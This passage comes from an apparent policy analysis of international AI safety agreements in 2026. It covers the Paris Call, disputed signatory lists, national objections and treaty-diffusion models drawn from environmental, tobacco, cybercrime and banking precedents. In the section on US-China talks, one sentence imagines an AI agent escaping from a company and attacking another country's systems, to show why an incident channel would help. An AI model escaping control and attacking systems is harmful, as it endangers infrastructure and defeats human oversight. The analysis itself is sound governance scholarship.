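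The Paris Call is firmer than September's appeal on some points and softer on others. It adds the shutdown mechanisms, the public repository and the whistleblower channels, but it does not call for mandatory testing before release. The appeal called for evaluators to have "sufficient access", whereas the developers in Paris promised to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets in outside testers on its own terms could presumably keep those terms. The Paris Call also includes no new international institution, though the signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

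The drafting history is not public, so this softening cannot all be attributed to the companies. Still, a company signing a promise about its own conduct has more reason to examine each word than a president calling on companies to act.

### Whose standards?

Much of what the Paris Call will mean in practice depends on one sentence, in which the signatories promise strict compliance with rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". They also accept oversight by those authorities and credible third-party evaluation, throughout a model's life.

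This could be demanding for states with strong national standards, such as France, Finland and the Netherlands. The EU's AI Act already sets rules there for powerful general models. A state with no such standards has nothing to enforce until it writes some or recognizes someone else's. "Recognized" is a flexible word, so an authority could recognize an international technical standard, another country's law or, most loosely, a developer's own safety framework.

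The Paris Call also does not specify which country's authority is competent when a company is based in one country and sells in another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the US government did not sign. If the competent authority is the one at home, their promise depends on what the US government requires. If it is the authority in each market, they have promised to follow rules that would mostly bind them there anyway. Either way, the promise adds little legally, though a company that has promised to comply strictly with national standards would find it awkward to fight one in public.

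The ten states' testing treaty had the same arrangement. The Paris Call also has no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA criticized its lack of shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Six states or nine?

Governments have published conflicting lists of who signed in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organizations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's page, posted a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and omits Sakana AI.

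The later list, on the Dutch page, is probably wrong, even though the statement is open to new endorsements and still being updated, according to the Canadian page. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters on 10 November that his government had not joined. The nine states on the Dutch page are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* listed the eight as participants and the six as signatories. The simplest explanation is that someone in The Hague copied the attendance list.

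Six is therefore the best-supported count. The UK or Sierra Leone may have signed, but neither appears to have announced it.

The wording differs between versions too. In the Élysée's text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's text leaves out verification. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, and the word appears in a preamble that binds nobody. The difference still matters because verification, meaning checks that parties are doing what they promised, is among the hardest subjects in any arms control or environmental negotiation.

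All six states except France had already signed the Call for Control in September. The other 15 countries that backed the Call are not on the Paris list, but this does not show that they refused to join, because most of their governments were not at the meeting. Al Bayan also reported that no EU officials took part, although the president of the European Commission had signed the Call.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

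### Japan accepts the aim and keeps its options on supervision

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the Paris meeting and published a summary of her remarks, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). She named cyberattacks and loss of control as security problems that cross borders. She said that Japan shares the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there can be various approaches, including different ways of supervising models, which governments should discuss further in international forums.

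Japan's absence is a little puzzling because the Paris Call already leaves safety standards to national authorities, which makes it close to a flexible agreement. Kihara explained that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage and that the government was still considering its response.

Takaichi offered to cooperate in other ways. She said Japan would deepen work with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing, drawing on its AI safety institute, and would host an AI summit soon. She also promised to urge governments to use the Hiroshima AI Process effectively. Japan launched that process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and the Paris Call cites it as part of its groundwork, so the two efforts could converge.

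### What the United States has signed, and its talks with China

The US still signs some AI declarations. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The declaration is about protecting the supply of chips, minerals and infrastructure amid competition with China, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The ten governments plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The published description does not mention testing models before release.

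Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call for Control. Joining a US-led group on supply chains evidently does not stop a government from supporting stricter oversight of frontier models.

US and Chinese economic officials also discussed creating a channel for communicating about AI concerns on 20 September, a day before the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the two sides pledged further talks on AI safety. They were preparing for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi on 24 September, where AI was expected to be on the agenda.

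A channel requires much less of the two governments than any of the multilateral texts. Neither has to change its domestic rules, accept foreign evaluators or agree on what a safe model is. A channel could still be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked systems in the other, and officials had to establish quickly that the attack was not deliberate. For that to work, the two governments would need to decide which incidents to report, who responds, and how much each will reveal about its own companies. The signatories in Paris left very similar questions open.

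### The UK's plan for the G20

The UK started this series of texts at Bletchley, but it was not among the first to join the Call for Control. That same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that at the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and said AI would be at the forefront of the presidency. His government wants to advance international standards while promoting uses of AI in areas such as cancer and dementia treatment.

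There is no agreement to assess yet. In early December 2026 the plan is a statement of intent for the following year.

Choosing the G20 as the forum makes sense in principle because its members include the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India, which were all absent from the Call for Control. The EU is also a member. But the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence it dislikes. The UK could probably get another text like the Bletchley Declaration through that process. A common requirement to test models before release would need the US and China to accept, in a larger group, something that neither has signed in 2026.

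## How does membership grow after an agreement opens?

Most agreements begin with a few states that join for their own reasons. In the ten states' testing treaty, the state with the old product law ratified within four months because it had nothing to change. An undecided neighbor might then reconsider. It can now see what ratifying involved, its software companies sell into the first state's market, and its ministers keep meeting a colleague who asks when they will join. If enough governments react this way, each new member makes others more likely to join, and growth speeds up until few candidates are left.

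The Council of Europe's AI convention has one ratification after 27 months. When each new member makes others more likely to join, a slow start is normal, so a low early count is weak evidence about the eventual total. But treaties that never gain many members also start slowly. No AI agreement is old enough to show whether a slow start leads to later growth, so the evidence has to come from other fields, mainly environmental treaties.

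### The norm cascade

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how governments follow one another. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for a certain kind of actor, here a state. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. Once a critical mass has done so, the norm "cascades", meaning that other governments follow even without much pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

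Women's suffrage is the main example. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The causes also changed, which is more telling than the faster pace. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, while afterwards some countries acted with none. Part of the jump may have come from newly independent states, which could write women's suffrage into a first constitution and had no old rule to overturn.

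Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. About 60 states, close to a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 joined the ban treaty that December. (They call these ratifications, but they were signatures. The fortieth ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force, came in September 1998.)

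The one-third figure is a pattern noticed afterwards in a few successful cases. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that they had no theory of why tipping happens and no way to predict when it will. A temperance campaign run by many of the same people who fought for suffrage never reached a tipping point.

Eighty-six countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is more than a third of today's states (about 65), but endorsing voluntary cooperation does not amount to adopting a norm of testing frontier models. September's Call for Control, which asks for mandatory tests, started with 20 countries.

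It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the goal suffers without it, as with a country that makes land mines. Not every critical state has to join, since the land-mine norm still spread rapidly after the US stayed out of the treaty. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, even argues that such norms can spread because great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states organize around that opposition. This probably carries over poorly to AI. A mine ban protects people wherever armies observe it, but most frontier developers are in the US and China, so a testing norm that neither country accepted would not cover most of the models it was meant for.

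### Do states really follow one another?

Membership can grow quickly even if no one joined because others did. Koubi, Bernauer and colleagues (2010) tested for such influence in *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* by examining how 180 countries dealt with 255 global environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Kalbhenn (2010), one of the team, gives the full design in *Democracy, International Interlinkages and Cooperation over Shared Resources*.

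The method is a form of event-history analysis, which studies how long it takes for something to happen. The researchers paired each treaty with every country that existed when it opened. Each year, a pair scores zero if the country has not yet ratified and one if it ratifies that year, after which the pair leaves the data. A statistical model estimates which conditions make ratification more likely. The conditions include the country's income, level of democracy and trade, and how many other countries had ratified by the previous year, in total, in the same region and in the same income group.

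Countries were more likely to ratify when others already had. Based on Kalbhenn's rounded coefficients, the odds that a given outsider ratifies in a given year are roughly a fifth higher with ten more members worldwide, and about a third higher if the share of members in its region is ten percentage points larger. The share of members among countries with similar incomes made no clear difference in the main model. Powerful countries were slower to ratify, but once they did, others tended to follow. The odds were about a third higher after China or India had ratified and about a fifth higher after the US had, while prior ratification by France, Russia or Brazil had no clear effect.

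These effects are small in absolute terms because fewer than one in a hundred of the yearly observations ends in a ratification. Raising the odds by a third might turn a 1 percent chance into 1.3 percent. Influence of this size adds up over a decade but would rarely decide what a parliament does in a given year. In the same data, an outsider's yearly chance of ratifying fell as a treaty aged, from about 2 percent in the first few years after opening to about 1 percent for the following decade, and lower after that. The average treaty had three ratifications after one year, eight after two and 17 after five. The AI convention is behind that pace, although so far only 57 countries and the EU are allowed to join it.

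Bernauer and Perrin (2010) argue that governments care about each other's ratifications because these signal, for instance, what the treaty costs to carry out and how it affects competitiveness. This seems right for AI, where finance ministries often ask first whether rival economies will accept the same burden.

However, neighbors may ratify together without influencing each other. An oil spill can alarm a whole coast at once, and EU members often ratify in a coordinated group. Many treaties in the sample were also regional in practice, so a Baltic fisheries agreement could make Baltic states appear to imitate each other. The regional effect remained when the researchers dropped such treaties and kept 113. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) describe how they worked out which countries could realistically join each of 258 agreements.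 They still found that a country's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80 percent if all its neighbors had ratified.

Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, seem to contradict this. They used treaties from 1972 to 2000 to estimate a separate influence for each pair of states, and concluded that states are less likely to ratify when others on their continent do. They suggest that a government may benefit from a neighbor's restraint without contributing, or may want to keep a cost advantage over that neighbor.

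Campbell and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that negative links between pairs of states are rare and tend to join states on the same continent. In the same model, the share of the region that has ratified still has a small positive coefficient, though it is not statistically significant. These results are compatible, because a region's ratifications may encourage most states that have not ratified while giving one or two direct competitors a reason to wait. Unlike the earlier study, Campbell and colleagues also found that positive influence runs mostly between economically similar states. They stress that their results are correlations.

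Which states get followed seems to depend on the treaty:

- For the biodiversity convention, regional peers sped up ratification and global peers did not, according to *Drivers of ratification rates in global biodiversity governance*.
- For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neighbors had no significant influence, but partners in green investment projects did, in a 2014 study by Sauquet that Bellelli and colleagues summarize.
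- For the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the EU promoted and the US opposed, Schneider and Urpelainen found in 2013 that third countries tended to side with whichever power they depended on more, economically or diplomatically.

The Cartagena case looks closest to AI in 2026. The EU has ratified the AI convention, the United States opposes global AI rules, and many governments depend on both for trade and on the United States for chips and security. If the pattern holds, membership would split according to those ties instead of spreading evenly outward from Europe.

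### A simple growth model

Companies that launch a new product have a similar forecasting problem, since some people buy on their own initiative and others buy because their friends have. The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven consumer durables. Applied to an agreement, it reads:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

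The left-hand side, dN/dt, is the number of new members per year. N is the number of members and M the number of possible members, so M − N is the number still outside. The first bracket is the rate at which each outsider joins. In it, p is the rate of joining independently of what others do, and q measures the strength of imitation, whose effect grows with the share of states already in.

At the start the second bracket is large, but there is hardly anyone to imitate. Near the end there are many members to imitate but few outsiders left. Growth is fastest in between, when the share of members reaches (q − p)/2q, a little under half. An agreement that opens with no members gets there after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. With q = 0.4, that is nine years if p = 0.01 and 4.6 years if p = 0.05. For an agreement with 100 possible members, the model gives:

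| Years after opening | Members if p = 0.01 | Members if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 49 |
| 10 | 59 | 91 |
| 15 | 92 | 99 |

These values are illustrative and do not come from treaty data. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values from product studies of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p (independent joining) and 0.38 to 0.53 for q (imitation). For a product, 0.4 is therefore an ordinary rate of imitation, while 0.05 would be an unusually high rate of independent joining.

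Early joiners strongly affect how fast membership grows. The amount of imitation is the same in both columns, yet after five years one agreement has more than three times as many members as the other. If p were zero, no government would ever join, however much governments copy each other. A diplomat trying to speed up adoption might therefore do better to find five states that are ready to ratify now than to lobby fifty that are waiting to see what others do.

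The model treats San Marino and the US as equal members and has no way for a member to leave. It also assumes that everyone in the target group eventually joins, as the textbook chapter *The Bass Model* makes explicit. It keeps p and q constant, although the environmental data suggest that interest in a treaty fades with age. An S-shaped curve can also appear without any imitation, for instance if most governments need five or six years to pass the necessary laws. The model is easy to fit to a finished curve, but using it to forecast a treaty's membership after one ratification would be guesswork.

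### The ozone treaties

The five agreements below are well known largely because they spread, so on their own they make growth seem more common than it is. They are still useful for seeing how membership grew.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 asked governments to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer, but it did not require them to cut any particular chemical. It needed 20 ratifications and took three and a half years to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol, which opened in September 1987, required industrialized countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. It entered into force in under 16 months, even though it needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

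The demanding Montreal Protocol gained members faster than the vague Vienna Convention, although tighter obligations generally reduce participation in environmental agreements. Scientific evidence helped, because British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna Convention opened. But the protocol also put states that stayed out at a disadvantage, because from 1990 parties had to ban CFC imports from them. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties added a fund to pay those countries' costs. Its first budget was $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

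American CFC producers fought regulation until 1986, when their lobby group endorsed international limits. By then they expected domestic regulation, and a treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. The British and French governments, which had resisted deep cuts, later accepted a full phase-out.

By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined both treaties. The protocol increased membership in the older convention, because a state cannot join the protocol without joining the convention.

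Researchers disagree about how much of this was imitation. Bellelli and colleagues report a 2016 estimate by Wagner that countries' ratifications reinforced each other and brought the average one forward by 208 days, or 12 percent, with trade ties the strongest cause. But Kalbhenn cites an earlier study by Wagner and one by Beron and colleagues that found no significant effect of trade interdependence. Even if the 12 percent estimate is right, other factors determined most of the time a typical country took to ratify.

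An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by restricting non-members' access to chips, cloud computing or large markets. The CFC industry's change of position would be harder to repeat, because CFC producers could sell a substitute, whereas a developer that has to hold back a model usually has nothing equivalent to sell.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement entered into force faster than any other treaty discussed here. Governments adopted it in December 2015 and opened it for signature on 22 April 2016, when 174 states and the EU signed and 15 states deposited their ratifications. To enter into force, it needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The US and China joined at the same time in early September, India joined on 2 October and the EU on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

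The Paris Agreement's design partly explains how quickly governments joined. Under pledge and review, a government could join without accepting a target that others had set. US negotiators also ensured that the emission targets were not legally binding, which allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote. The timing of the US election on 8 November explains the rest. Governments wanted the agreement in force before then, because once it was, a new president could not leave for four years. This was more a response to a deadline than a cascade, and the model has no term for deadlines.

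Some governments initially objected that the Paris Agreement was too weak. Nicaragua refused to join for that reason, but joined in 2017. Türkiye, which wanted access to climate finance, ratified in 2021. Membership eventually reached 195, with Iran, Libya and Yemen still outside.

The US has since left twice, first in November 2020 and again in January 2026, after rejoining in February 2021. No other party followed it the first time, which suggests that states imitate each other more in joining than in leaving, though one episode is thin evidence. Exit clauses like the one the US used are common. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly set out how a single state may leave, but not when the treaty as a whole should end.

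An AI agreement that a US president can join by signature may gain the US as a member within months and lose it in the next term. If many other members joined because the US had, its departure would do more than reduce the membership by one.

Countries appear more likely to join an agreement when a large power does. Campbell and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened if the US had not ratified the original UN climate convention in 1992. The estimated chance that Russia would ratify by 2000 fell from 85 percent to about 40 percent. They found little direct influence of the US on Russia, so most of that effect came through other countries. The simulation is based on correlations, so the real effect could be much smaller.

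### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control opened in June 2003 and needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, which it did 20 months later, in February 2005. It had about 160 parties by the end of 2008 and has 183 today.

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a useful comparison for AI agreements because several governments had a direct stake in the industry it regulates. Japan's government owned a large part of Japan Tobacco, and China's government runs the world's biggest cigarette maker. Both resisted strong provisions during the negotiations, as did the US and Germany, but Japan still joined in 2004 and China in 2005.

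The text of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control made joining fairly easy. It allows no reservations, but it limits many duties to what national law or capability allows. For example, a party must ban tobacco advertising only as far as its constitution permits, which addressed an objection from Germany. Health ministries and campaign groups also gave governments a reason to join that had nothing to do with trade, and few politicians wanted to defend smoking in public.

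The US signed the WHO tobacco control treaty in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Indonesia, which has a very large tobacco industry, never signed, and Malawi, which depends on leaf exports, waited until 2023 to join. So states with a powerful industry can join early if the terms are flexible enough, but some will not. AI companies are in a better position than tobacco companies were, because governments want more of what they make.

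The convention's first protocol, on smuggling, also needed 40 ratifications. It opened in January 2013 and entered into force in September 2018. States had brought the general treaty into force in 20 months, but they took more than three times as long with this more specific agreement, which required licensing and a system for tracking cigarette packs. An AI framework convention that left its testing rules to a later protocol could see a similar delay before those rules took effect.

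### The Budapest Convention on cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, an older Council of Europe treaty, is the closest match to the AI convention. It requires parties to criminalize a list of offenses, such as hacking and computer fraud, to give their police certain powers over electronic evidence, and to help each other's investigations. Each state writes its own criminal law to do this and can make reservations to several articles. Like the AI convention, the treaty needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

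It opened on 23 November 2001 with 30 signatures on the first day, against ten for the AI convention. The ratifications came more slowly:

| Ratification | Budapest Convention | Months after opening | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Albania, June 2002 | 7 | EU, May 2026 (20 months) |
| Second | Croatia, October 2002 | 11 | None |
| Third | Estonia, May 2003 | 18 | None |
| Fourth | Hungary, December 2003 | 24 | None |
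| Fifth | Lithuania, March 2004 | 28 | None |

The Budapest Convention had four ratifications 27 months after opening, and its fifth came within another month. The AI convention, now 27 months old, would need three more ratifications to match that, and a fourth by the end of December 2026 to keep pace. It is clearly behind, though ratification by three or four small countries would close the gap.

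None of the first five states to ratify was a large power or yet an EU member, though three were about to join the EU and the other two hoped to. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis that states insecure about their international standing adopt new norms most eagerly. Richer signatories took longer. The US ratified after almost five years, the UK after nine and a half, Japan after more than ten and Canada after more than 13. The same four governments pressed for a free choice on private companies in the AI convention. If that convention follows the same pattern, the next ratifications will come from states such as Albania, Moldova or Montenegro, and the G7 members outside the EU will be slow to ratify.

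The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime grew slowly at first, reaching about 30 members by the end of 2010, but it had about 80 by 2025. Many of the later members were outside Europe. The Council of Europe helped by training police and prosecutors in countries that wanted to join. The practical benefit of joining was faster access to evidence held abroad, which became more valuable with each new member. An AI agreement would attract countries in a similar way only if members got something that outsiders did not, such as test results or warnings about incidents.

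Russia never joined. It objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government, and it campaigned for a rival UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. India and Brazil disliked having to accept a text they had not helped write. Brazil joined anyway in 2022, but India has not. The AI convention could face the same complaint, since neither country took part in negotiating it.

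### The Basel bank standards

Bank regulators spread a common rule across much of the world without a treaty. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 12 mostly rich countries, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The standard had no legal force, but each member wrote it into national rules, with a deadline at the end of 1992, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version.

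The early resistance came from inside the group. Japanese banks held little capital and were growing fast abroad, and several European governments disliked the proposed definition of capital. In January 1987 the US and the UK announced a joint standard of their own, which they might then apply to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with them within the year. The final accord let banks count part of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital, which suited the Japanese.

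Countries outside the Basel Committee had no vote on its capital standard and no formal duty to follow it, but their banks wanted to operate and borrow in the major financial centers. Supervisors there asked how well a foreign bank's home country regulated it, and investors came to treat the 8 percent capital ratio as a sign of soundness. This made following the standard easier than explaining a decision not to.

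Adopting the standard in name was easier than following its rules. The committee began to check its members' rules, and in 2014 it found the EU's version "materially non-compliant". A later package of reforms was due to start in 2022 but did not take effect in the EU until 2025, and then only in part.

The public AI testing institutes that began to work together after the Seoul summit look a little like the early Basel Committee, which was also a small group of technical bodies from rich countries that could agree on methods without asking parliaments. But bank supervisors could close a bank or keep it out of a market, while most AI institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model. The kind of pressure that worked for Basel would have to come from regulators who control access to a big market, as the EU does under its AI Act.

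### Treaties that stalled

Slower and failed cases correct the impression that membership grows by itself once an agreement is open.

| Agreement | Opened | Needed for entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | April 2016 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | Under 7 months |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | Under 16 months |
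| Tobacco convention | June 2003 | 40 parties | 20 months |
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | 5 parties | 31 months |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | March 1985 | 20 parties | 42 months |
| Tobacco smuggling protocol | January 2013 | 40 parties | Almost 6 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | March 1998 | 55 parties, including rich countries with 55% of that group's emissions | Almost 7 years |
| UN watercourses convention | May 1997 | 35 parties | 17 years |
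| Nuclear test ban treaty | September 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The times are not strictly comparable, because a threshold of five is much easier to reach than one of 55. The Budapest and AI conventions look even slower given their lower threshold.

Kyoto addressed the same problem as Paris and involved many of the same governments, but it gave each rich country a fixed target. The US refused to ratify, so the treaty could not meet the emissions threshold for taking effect without Russia. Russia bargained until late 2004 before it joined, by which time most of the world had ratified.

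The General Assembly vote on the UN convention on shared rivers was a very poor predictor of ratification. 103 states voted for the text and only three voted against it, but it took 17 years for 35 states to ratify it. Upstream states saw mostly duties in the convention, neighbors often had their own river treaties already, and states lost nothing by waiting. Voting for the text did not commit a state to join, just as endorsing a statement at an AI summit does not.

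More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, far beyond any plausible tipping point, and countries other than North Korea have generally refrained from nuclear tests since 1998. But the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it, and the US, China, India and several others have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

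## What drives early objections, and when do they fade?

Some early objections to international agreements fade, but what objectors say at the time is a poor guide to which ones will. Japan and China opposed strong provisions in the tobacco talks, yet both had joined the convention by 2005. The nuclear test ban and the Kyoto Protocol stalled because key governments stayed out.

The record of objections to AI agreements covers only three years. But several governments have publicly given their reasons and then acted, so we can check whether those reasons explain their actions.

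### Grounds for objecting

Many objections are about who decides. Abbott and Snidal use the term "sovereignty cost" for what a state loses when it gives up that power. The state may only get a result it dislikes, or it may lose authority over a whole area of policy. Sovereignty costs are highest when an outside body makes the decisions, and when the subject touches national security or a government's relations with its own citizens. An international AI regulator could raise all of these concerns. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control".

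Trump's government does not object to control of AI as such. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the government had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The case for keeping that power at home is serious. Frontier models are also military and intelligence tools. An international body that could halt a release might do so in a crisis, at the urging of states that build no such models, and American voters could not remove its officials.

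Governments also worry about their companies falling behind rivals. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Suppose one developer spends three months testing a model and its foreign competitor spends a week. Under a flexible agreement both may have complied, and outsiders usually cannot see which tested properly. A government that cares about safety can still refuse to join if it doubts that its rival will be honest. The organizers of September's Call for Control tried to avoid this objection by not asking for a slowdown, according to the Greek outlet Infocom.

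An agreement can also clash with existing law. The Biden administration faced this problem in the Council of Europe talks, where it could offer only what American law already allowed. In a newer example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which might protect the companies already in the lead. If an agreement relies on developers to settle common standards among themselves, American companies may want legal protection before they start.

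Vague duties usually make an agreement easier to join, but they can also deter a careful government, because its lawyers can't tell how campaigners, courts or a later conference will interpret them. The UK gave a similar reason in 2025, when it complained that the Paris summit statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

Other governments accept the aim but distrust the forum. At a G20 meeting it hosted on 1 September 2026, the US asked members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington wanted no institution that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favored a UN body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Infocom reports that he left its form open because some governments have doubts about the UN itself.

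Finally, countries that came late to AI may suspect that the leaders are writing rules to stay ahead. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for China's World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue that differences in development and in the capacity to govern AI hold back cooperation. They also complain that some countries use export controls to gain strategic advantage. The fairness argument is strong. A poor country that signs up to mandatory testing may have to rely on foreign evaluators, while the companies best able to afford the tests are already at the frontier. Rich countries can be late developers too. The British peer Luciana Berger told Fortune (2026) that the UK is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models".

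Letting each party choose its own means answers some of these objections, because it keeps most decisions at home and avoids most clashes with domestic law. But it doesn't prevent a rival from choosing weaker means, it tends to make vagueness worse, and it doesn't help when a government dislikes the forum.

### The UK accepts the substance and stays off the lists

In September 2024 the UK signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is meant to become binding. On 11 February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's non-binding statement. Canada and Japan signed the convention on the sidelines of the summit that same day, according to the Government of Canada (2025), and they also backed the statement.

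Downing Street's second complaint was that the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. It denied that its refusal to sign had anything to do with the US, which had also refused. A spokesperson said that the UK would sign only what was in its national interest, according to CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, supported the refusal for reasons the government had not given. UKAI's chief executive mentioned the industry's growing need for energy and the chance to keep working closely with American partners, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

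If the government's stated reasons were its real ones, the UK should have been more willing to sign a clearer text with more about security. The Call for Control was such a text, at least by the standards of these declarations, but the UK did not sign it in September 2026 either.

The former Cabinet minister Darren Jones offered another explanation, writing that the UK's AI Security Institute has special access to American models, which is "partly why" the government would want to stay in step with Washington. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* also quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying, before his first meeting with Trump, that he wanted to assure the president that Britain would balance regulation against AI's benefits. Burnham's UN speech that week included a UK-US partnership on AI in defense, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'*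 (2026).

Jones is no longer a minister, so this is informed opinion, but it is the best case for British caution. The institute can test American models before release only with permission. If the UK lost that access by signing a one-page appeal, the world might end up with less testing. But the institute was already losing access. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, cites a Financial Times report that the institute had not been offered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and writes that officials suspect access now depends on the US government as well as the companies.

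Over the autumn the UK moved closer to the countries that had signed. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) lists work on standards that each country could recognize, more information sharing and possibly coordinated evaluations. Burnham then joined President Macron's meeting on 9 November. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what Burnham said there but does not mention a signature, which is another reason to doubt the Dutch list that names the UK as a Paris Call signatory.

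On 30 November Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out. The first is that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and the third is that independent experts should be able to check their work. The fourth is that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

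Much of this is in the Call for Control. The main thing missing is the word "mandatory", although officials had already threatened companies with legislation if they were not open about new models. So the UK's objection probably has more to do with how Washington would react to a British signature, and perhaps with wanting to lead the effort itself, than with the Call's contents.

### France sits out one text and hosts another

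France did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, but seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call. The Élysée's version of the Paris Call credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork. French officials do not appear to have explained why they praised a text they had not signed.

France may have objected to mandatory testing, since it has its own developer, Mistral. Or Macron may have wanted his own text, negotiated with the companies. The second explanation seems a bit more likely, but both are guesses. The Call for Control is still open for signature, so if France signed now, that would be evidence against the first explanation.

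### What the US rejects and what it accepts

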